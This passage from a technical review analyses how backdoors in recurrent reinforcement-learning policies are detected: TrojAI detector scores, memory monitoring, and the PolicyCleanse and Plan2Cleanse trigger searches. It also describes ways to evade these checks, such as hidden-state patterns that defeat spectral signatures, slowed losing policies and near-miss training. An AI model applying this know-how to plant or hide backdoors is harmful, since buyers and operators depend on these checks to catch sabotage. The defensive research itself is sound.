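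The 17 detectors that reached a set performance threshold in the Colorful Memory round had a mean AUC of 0.947. Given one backdoored policy and one clean one, they would on average rank the backdoored one as more suspicious about 95 per cent of the time. Their mean cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers, was 0.391. A detector would get the same score by always giving the right answer a probability of 68 per cent, and would score 0.693 by always answering "50 per cent". The detectors were therefore better at ranking policies than at giving reliable probabilities. These averages overstate how well a typical submission performed because they leave out the detectors below the threshold.

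Memory doesn't make a backdoor undetectable, but the teams had sets of example models that a buyer lacks. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) provides a public set of Colorful Memory models for developing detectors. For the Safety Gymnasium round, NIST's *rl-safetygymnasium-oct2024-train* states that a known percentage of the training models contain a known trigger. A detector can learn from such a set what backdoored policies for one task have in common. Vyas and colleagues object that few users could afford this for a task such as driving, because they would have to train many policies themselves. They say a TrojAI lava round had 300 models.

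A major advantage of detecting a backdoor from the weights is that the trigger never has to occur. Reese and colleagues found that analysing weights worked only when reference models were available, and worked best on smaller models. In 2019, Yang and colleagues reported that their backdoored agents seemed to use more memory cells than agents without a backdoor. They thought this might show in the distribution of an LSTM's weights, but they didn't test it.

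### Which failures are inherent

If a policy responds to the same observation in two different ways, and chance doesn't explain the difference, its memory must have differed. An active backdoor that depends on memory therefore always leaves a trace somewhere in the hidden state. A detector can still miss this trace if it examines only the last layer, pools all time steps or groups recordings by action. Recording the complete memory, including the cell state, and comparing similar moments would avoid some of these failures.

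The trace can still be hard to recognise. Suppose two entries of the memory normally rise and fall together between −1 and 1, and the trigger sets one to 0.5 and the other to −0.5. A detector that checks one neuron at a time would miss this, because both values are within their normal ranges. Spectral signatures would do even worse, because the direction of greatest variation is (1, 1)/√2, which gives the triggered memory a score of ((0.5 − 0.5)/√2)² = 0, the lowest possible. A detector that checked whether the two entries moved together would catch it.

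An attacker who controls training could aim for hidden states of this kind. Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that activation clustering would be difficult to evade, but they assumed an attacker who can influence only the training examples, not the network or how it is trained. In most of the experiments with sequence triggers, the attacker trains the policy. None of these studies reports training a recurrent policy to evade a monitor of its memory, so it is unknown how well this would work.

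Unusual memory may serve a legitimate purpose, and better monitoring can't change that. An agent without a backdoor may need to remember its way out of a dead end, and a control policy may need to remember a rare pump fault. An alarm doesn't prove sabotage, but it can justify handing control to a person or a simple backup controller.

A monitor cannot find the malicious state in recordings where the trigger never occurred. In a working plant, it can react once the trigger occurs. A buyer who wants to see the malicious state before deploying the policy has to produce the complete trigger sequence, or start the policy from a memory that already contains most of it.

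## Searching for whole trigger sequences

A buyer with a simulator can use a program to search for the complete trigger sequence. Two published methods do this for backdoors that respond to another agent's actions. In both, the program controls that agent and looks for moves after which the suspect policy performs badly. *PolicyCleanse* (2023) trains a second neural network to choose the moves, while *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) explores a tree of possible moves.

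### Training an opponent to cause a collapse

In BackdooRL, certain moves by the opponent switch the victim to a losing policy. *PolicyCleanse* starts from the observation that once this policy is active, the victim does badly even against an opponent that stands still or moves at random. The victim's total reward is clearly below normal only after about 40 steps, so a tester should make some moves, then stop and wait to see whether the reward drops.

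Each practice game has two phases. The opponent first makes N moves (10 in the humanoid games and 40 with ants), then stands still for 50 steps while the victim plays on. The victim's weights stay fixed throughout. During the first phase, the opponent earns the negative of the victim's reward at each step. At the end it receives a large bonus or penalty:

R_end = +1000 if R_sum ≥ T, otherwise −1000

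R_sum is the negative of the victim's total reward during the wait, so it is high when the victim does badly. PPO, the training algorithm, then adjusts the opponent, which gradually learns moves that lead to a collapse.

For ants, the threshold T is four scaled median absolute deviations above the median from 500 games in which the victim faces a motionless opponent. Neural Cleanse uses the same outlier measure with a looser limit. In the humanoid games, the test is whether the victim falls over.

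The calibration for ants could miss BackdooRL's main trigger, an opponent that stands still. A victim with that backdoor would also collapse in the calibration games, raising the threshold. *PolicyCleanse* largely avoids this problem in its experiments because it uses randomly chosen trigger moves.

### Results for PolicyCleanse

*PolicyCleanse* tested 50 backdoored and 50 honestly trained policies for each type of agent and game. The backdoored policies were two-layer LSTMs with a 25-step trigger. Because the starting position affects whether a trigger works, *PolicyCleanse* trains a separate opponent for each random seed and calls a policy backdoored if any seed produces a trigger. With several seeds, it classified every policy correctly.

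A single seed was less reliable. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6 per cent of seeds produced a trigger for ants and at least 36.6 per cent for humanoids. At these rates, if seeds are independent, a buyer would need 38 seeds for ants or 11 for humanoids to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a trigger. But in another experiment in the same paper, one seed detected about 80 per cent of the backdoors in three of the games, and three seeds detected all of them. The lower rates may come from attack variants that make the victim stand still or move at random, since these were harder to detect.

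A search of 2,500 iterations took about six hours on one graphics card. Running 38 such searches one after another would take more than nine days, although they can run in parallel.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the honestly trained policies had no memory and learned by reinforcement learning, while the backdoored ones were all LSTMs and learned by imitation. A better comparison would use honest LSTM policies trained to imitate normal games. Even then, finding no false alarms among 50 policies would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below about 6 per cent.

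In Sumo, the honest policies did have LSTMs, but the backdoors were unusually easy to find. The victims often failed when the opponent did anything out of the ordinary, and even the moves of an untrained search network could make them fail.

### Retraining, and an attacker who expects the test

To repair a policy, *PolicyCleanse* records games in which the discovered moves made the policy collapse. It replaces the policy's bad actions with ones that earn more reward, then trains the policy to imitate these corrected games along with normal ones. The buyer needs access to the weights to do this retraining. The repaired policies had win rates at least three percentage points higher than policies retrained with Wang and colleagues' method, which uses only normal games.

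To simulate an attacker, the researchers also made the losing policy lose more and more slowly until the test no longer detected it, which took 10 to 13 rounds of adjustment. The resulting backdoors evaded detection in all four games, but they took 14 to 59 per cent longer to make the victim lose, and their effectiveness fell by more than 19.6 per cent. In three games, victims did almost as well with the trigger as without it.

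*PolicyCleanse* concludes that attackers have little reason to evade it this way. That holds for an attacker who must win a short game before the victim's memory fades. But a saboteur at a chemical plant might accept slow damage, and Yang and colleagues' grid-walking agents could remember their false destination over long walks.

### A tree of possible moves

*Plan2Cleanse* needs no opponent network. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The root of the tree is a state of the game, each branch is one action by the opponent, and a path from the root is a possible trigger sequence. The search proceeds as follows:

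1. Follow promising branches from the root to a point where the tree can grow.
2. Choose a new opponent action there. With probability ω, pick it at random from the whole range of actions. Otherwise, pick one near the best action tried at that point so far.
3. Simulate this action and the victim's response, then continue the game to a fixed depth (10 steps for humanoids, 60 for ants).
4. Score the sequence by how badly the victim did, and pass the score back up the tree.
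5. When the budget runs out, replay the sequences with the highest scores and keep those that reliably make the victim fail.

The score is the victim's expected discounted reward with the sign reversed:

Q = E[Σ γ^(t−1) · (−r_t)]

In step 2, "near" means closer to the best action than to any other action tried at that point. Suppose the opponent's action is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.6, 0.1 and 0.7, with scores of 2, 3 and 9. The best action is 0.7, so the next one comes from the range between 0.4 and 1. If it is 0.5 and scores 12, the range shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.6. The search therefore narrows around the actions where the victim does worst, while the random picks still test other actions.

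When the search passes scores back, it keeps the highest one instead of averaging:

Q(s_t, a_t) ← −r_t + γ · max Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

If an action has 99 harmless continuations and one disastrous one, the maximum reflects the disaster, while an average would hide it. The maximum also reflects disasters that happen by chance, so the search needs the replay at the end.

For ants, a replayed sequence counts as a trigger if the victim's loss is more than four scaled median deviations above the median for 500 random sequences. If losses were normally distributed, about one random sequence in 32,000 would exceed this limit, so it would happen in about 3 per cent of searches that try 1,000 sequences. For humanoids, a sequence counts as a trigger if the victim falls.

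### Detection rates

The tests also included a simulated mobile network, in which the policy assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The attacker controls one phone and triggers the backdoor through a series of signal measurements. A sequence counts as a trigger if it disrupts another phone's previously stable connection.

*Plan2Cleanse* trained ten backdoored policies for each environment and ran each search method with 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table shows the share of seeds for which the search found at least one valid trigger.

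| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Wireless, backdoor nearly always responds | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Wireless, backdoor responds moderately often | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Wireless, backdoor rarely responds | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

The tree search did much better in four of the five cases. With ants, the trained opponent was hardly better than random moves. *Plan2Cleanse* attributes random search's success there to the ant's limited range of movement. PolicyCleanse would probably have done better with a larger budget, because its own paper reports about 80 per cent for humanoids after 3,000 episodes.

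A buyer can use several seeds, and so might catch a larger share of backdoored policies than these figures suggest. At a rate of 0.735, four independent seeds would find a trigger more than 99 per cent of the time, and at 0.121 it would take 36. But these rates are averages, and the search may fail on some policies whatever the seed. The standard deviation for PolicyCleanse in the last row is 0.133, which is larger than the average. If it measures differences between policies, some backdoors may have been almost impossible for PolicyCleanse to find.

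The last row also needs careful interpretation. Its backdoors are hard to find partly because they rarely respond to their own triggers, which limits their use to an attacker. A backdoor with a precise sequence trigger would pose a different challenge, since it would nearly always respond to the right sequence and ignore all others.

### How many steps it takes to find a trigger

According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the tree search needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger for humanoids, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. For ants, the figures were 384 and 1,296.

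These figures can't be the number of steps needed to find the first trigger. Forty-six steps are enough for only about five sequences of ten steps, and the first few sequences in a tree search are little better than random. In the same experiments, random search found a humanoid trigger for only 3 per cent of seeds, or about one success in 33,000 episodes. The published averages are probably the total number of simulated steps divided by the total number of triggers found. Once the search has found one trigger, it can quickly find many slight variations of it, and each would lower the average. A buyer checking whether a policy has a backdoor would need to know the number of steps to the first trigger.

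### Replanning during the game

*Plan2Cleanse* can also protect a policy while it is running, without changing its weights. The detection search produces a tree of known trigger actions and the regions around them. It also marks several states before each failure as dangerous so that the defence can intervene early.

If the real opponent's action falls into a dangerous region, the program searches again, this time over the victim's own actions. It simulates 500 continuations of four or five steps (the paper gives both figures). It adds noise to the policy's proposed actions in the first few steps, then follows the policy exactly. The victim then takes the first action of the best continuation. When no dangerous action occurs, the policy runs unchanged.

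For humanoids, the backdoored policy won 34.7 per cent of games with the trigger. Retraining with PolicyCleanse raised this to 39.7 per cent, and replanning raised it to 53.3 per cent. A policy trained without a backdoor won 47.0 per cent, so replanning must have done more than cancel the backdoor. A player that can simulate 500 continuations before a move has an advantage whether or not its policy is backdoored. Running the policy trained without a backdoor with the same replanning would show how much of the gain comes from this advantage.

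With ants, PolicyCleanse did better than replanning, winning 40.3 per cent of games compared with 31.3 per cent. *Plan2Cleanse* suggests that the trigger's effects are subtler and more spread out in ants. This is consistent with BackdooRL, where triggered ants took about four times as long to lose as humanoids. A few steps of lookahead would therefore reveal little of the damage.

In the wireless network, replanning kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes a second even for the two less responsive groups of backdoors, compared with 12.1 for a policy without a backdoor. Each intervention took about 26 milliseconds, fast enough for the network's control loop. For a humanoid, the program has to simulate about 2,000 steps per decision, and the paper doesn't report how long an intervention takes.

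### What happens to the policy's memory

A tree search returns to an earlier state whenever it tries another branch. *Plan2Cleanse* writes the policy as a function of the current state alone, which is adequate only if the simulator's saved state contains everything that influences the policy. A recurrent policy's hidden state is usually stored outside the simulator, so the search must save and restore it separately.

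The simplified chemical tank from earlier shows what can go wrong. The trigger is a temperature reading of +1, then −1, then +1, and the policy's memory counts the matched readings. Suppose the search has tried +1 then −1, and returns to that point to try +1 next.

| Memory when the search returns | Count before the last reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | 2 | Valve shuts, and the search finds the trigger |
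| Reset | 0 | Valve stays normal, and the search misses the trigger |
| Left over from the previous branch | Anything from 0 to 3 | Depends on the previous branch |

The third case can also cause false alarms. If the previous branch completed the trigger, the count stays at 3, and every later branch appears to shut the valve. Replaying the sequences from a fresh start would expose these false alarms, but it can't find a trigger the search missed.

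A buyer who can't save the hidden state can replay the game from the beginning for every branch. Suppose the search starts 60 steps into a game and tries 1,000 sequences of ten steps. Replay takes 70,000 steps, compared with 10,000 if the hidden state can be saved. Each replay must also reproduce the original game exactly, including any random choices the policy makes. If the supplier runs the policy on its own server, the buyer may not be able to control those choices.

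Memory is a problem for replanning too. Replacing the victim's action doesn't stop the opponent from finishing the trigger or the policy from observing it. When the opponent returns to normal moves, *Plan2Cleanse* returns control to a policy that may now remember the complete trigger. The humanoid results show that replanning can still help. But if a backdoor has a long-lasting effect, *Plan2Cleanse* might have to keep replanning until the end of the game or restore the hidden state from before the trigger.

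### Whether partial triggers guide the search

Tree search beats random search only if some incomplete or inexact triggers already make the victim do worse, which was probably true of the backdoors in these experiments. A humanoid's action consists of 17 numbers, so a ten-step sequence contains 170. If random search succeeds about once in 33,000 episodes, each episode is about as likely to succeed as someone is to guess 15 coin tosses correctly. Random search would find a trigger that constrained all 170 numbers, even loosely, far less often, so a very wide range of sequences must have activated the backdoors.

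The BackdooRL results also fit this. *PolicyCleanse* gives 25 steps as BackdooRL's default trigger length. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent that stood still for only five steps reduced the victim's wins by nearly half. If Wang and colleagues tested the same victims at every length, the five-step version was a partial trigger with a large effect. A search could detect that effect and extend the sequence from there.

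In one experiment, the search seems to have worked without guidance. When *Plan2Cleanse* removed all rewards except +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the search still found triggers for nearly every seed. But the published algorithm adds up the victim's rewards over only ten steps for humanoids, and few games should end that soon, so almost all the sums would have been zero. Perhaps the simulated games ran to the end, in which case the final result could guide the search, but the paper doesn't explain this.

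If an attacker used near-miss training in Run to Goal, as Chen and colleagues did with their driving agents, partial triggers would no longer guide the search. Fewer action sequences would also work as triggers. If the training halved the range of accepted actions at each of ten steps, the trigger would be 1,024 times rarer, and random search would find it only about once in 34 million episodes. Running all 500 seeds for 1,000 episodes each would then give about a 1.5 per cent chance of finding it.

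It is unknown how far an attacker could narrow a trigger in practice, and a narrower trigger is harder to deliver through a noisy environment. Neither paper reports a test on backdoors with near-miss training, so the detection rates apply to fairly tolerant triggers. They don't show how well the search would work against a policy that accepted only a precise pattern, such as the intended five-step movement in StarCraft.

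Both methods also need a measurable loss. *Plan2Cleanse* still worked with random noise added to the rewards, and it lets the buyer define other signs of failure, such as a fall, but the buyer has to think of the right sign in advance. If a backdoor made the tank policy waste heating energy while level and temperature stayed within the safe range, the reward would not change. The harm must also appear within the simulated period, so a ten-step search could miss a backdoor that stays inactive until a critical decision.

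### Honest policies also collapse

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) used almost the same procedure as PolicyCleanse, but on victims without backdoors. It kept each victim fixed and used PPO to train an opponent that beat it. Before this, the victims had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Most of the victims had LSTMs.

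In You Shall Not Pass, where the victim had no memory, the trained opponent won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the victim fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the victim, the victim won 99 per cent of games, so the opponent's wins had depended on the victim observing its position. In the humanoid version of Sumo, an opponent that knelt in the centre made one LSTM victim fall in 88 per cent of games.

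A test for whether some opponent can make the policy fall would flag these policies, even though they have no backdoor. Monitoring their internal values might not help, because the trained opponents also produced highly unusual values in the victims' networks.

However, neither detection method reported a valid trigger in an honest policy. This may be partly because of how much they searched. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps. If each PolicyCleanse iteration plays one humanoid game of 60 steps, as its published algorithm suggests, 2,500 iterations amount to only 150,000 steps. A short search may be enough to find a tolerant backdoor but not a natural weakness. This advantage would shrink with better-hidden backdoors, because the longer search they require could also uncover natural weaknesses.

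The waiting phase in PolicyCleanse should also reduce false alarms. Its opponent has to stop after 10 or 40 moves, whereas the opponents in *Adversarial Policies* could behave oddly all game. In Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues found that a motionless opponent won less than 1 per cent of games, so a policy without a backdoor should usually recover once the opponent stops moving. The waiting phase doesn't help if the victim is already falling, and both methods use a fall as the criterion for humanoids.

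The check on honest policies in *Plan2Cleanse* is also less clear for Atari games, where the method looks for trigger patches on the screen. It covers one square of the image at a time and gives that square a vote if the policy's action changes. The stated rule accepts a patch if one square gets more votes than any other. For an honest policy, one square got 9 of the 18 votes from 1,000 frames, which satisfies the rule unless another square also got 9. *Plan2Cleanse* dismisses this result because the square didn't have a majority and its votes came from less than 1 per cent of the frames. But one real trigger got only 14 votes from the same number of frames. These tests involve single-step triggers, but they show that the number of false alarms depends on the threshold the researchers choose.

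*PolicyGuard* (2026) presents a newer defence that checks individual steps while the policy runs. The paper criticises existing methods for needing access to the network's internals, judging only whole policies or trajectories, or covering few types of attack. These criticisms do not cover natural weaknesses, which a step-by-step defence would also have to distinguish from backdoors.

### Whether a failure proves intent

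If a search finds ten moves that reliably make a policy fall, the policy has a dangerous weakness, but not necessarily a planted one. *Plan2Cleanse* supports its claim to have found planted triggers by comparing the sequences it discovered with the real triggers. For humanoids, the discovered sequences were an average distance of 2.5 from the real trigger, while normal behaviour was 3.7 from it. The discovered sequences were therefore related to the planted ones but not copies of them. A buyer can't make this comparison, because it requires the real trigger.

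If a policy has been repaired and a new search finds another sequence that makes it fail, that sequence could be another natural weakness rather than a second backdoor. Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim policy that had no backdoor against the opponent that had beaten it, and that opponent's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. A new search then found another opponent that won at least as often as the first had.

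Intent may not matter much when deciding whether to use the policy, because a controller that collapses after ten moves that another agent could make is unsafe either way. Intent matters if the buyer wants to hold the supplier responsible or decide whether to trust its other products. The buyer could get stronger evidence about intent by presenting the same moves to several honestly trained policies for the same task. If they all collapse, the weakness probably comes from the task or the usual training method. If only the purchased policy collapses, a backdoor is more likely, although an accident in that one training run could have the same effect. However, the buyer would have to train these other policies, which is the work they bought a finished policy to avoid.
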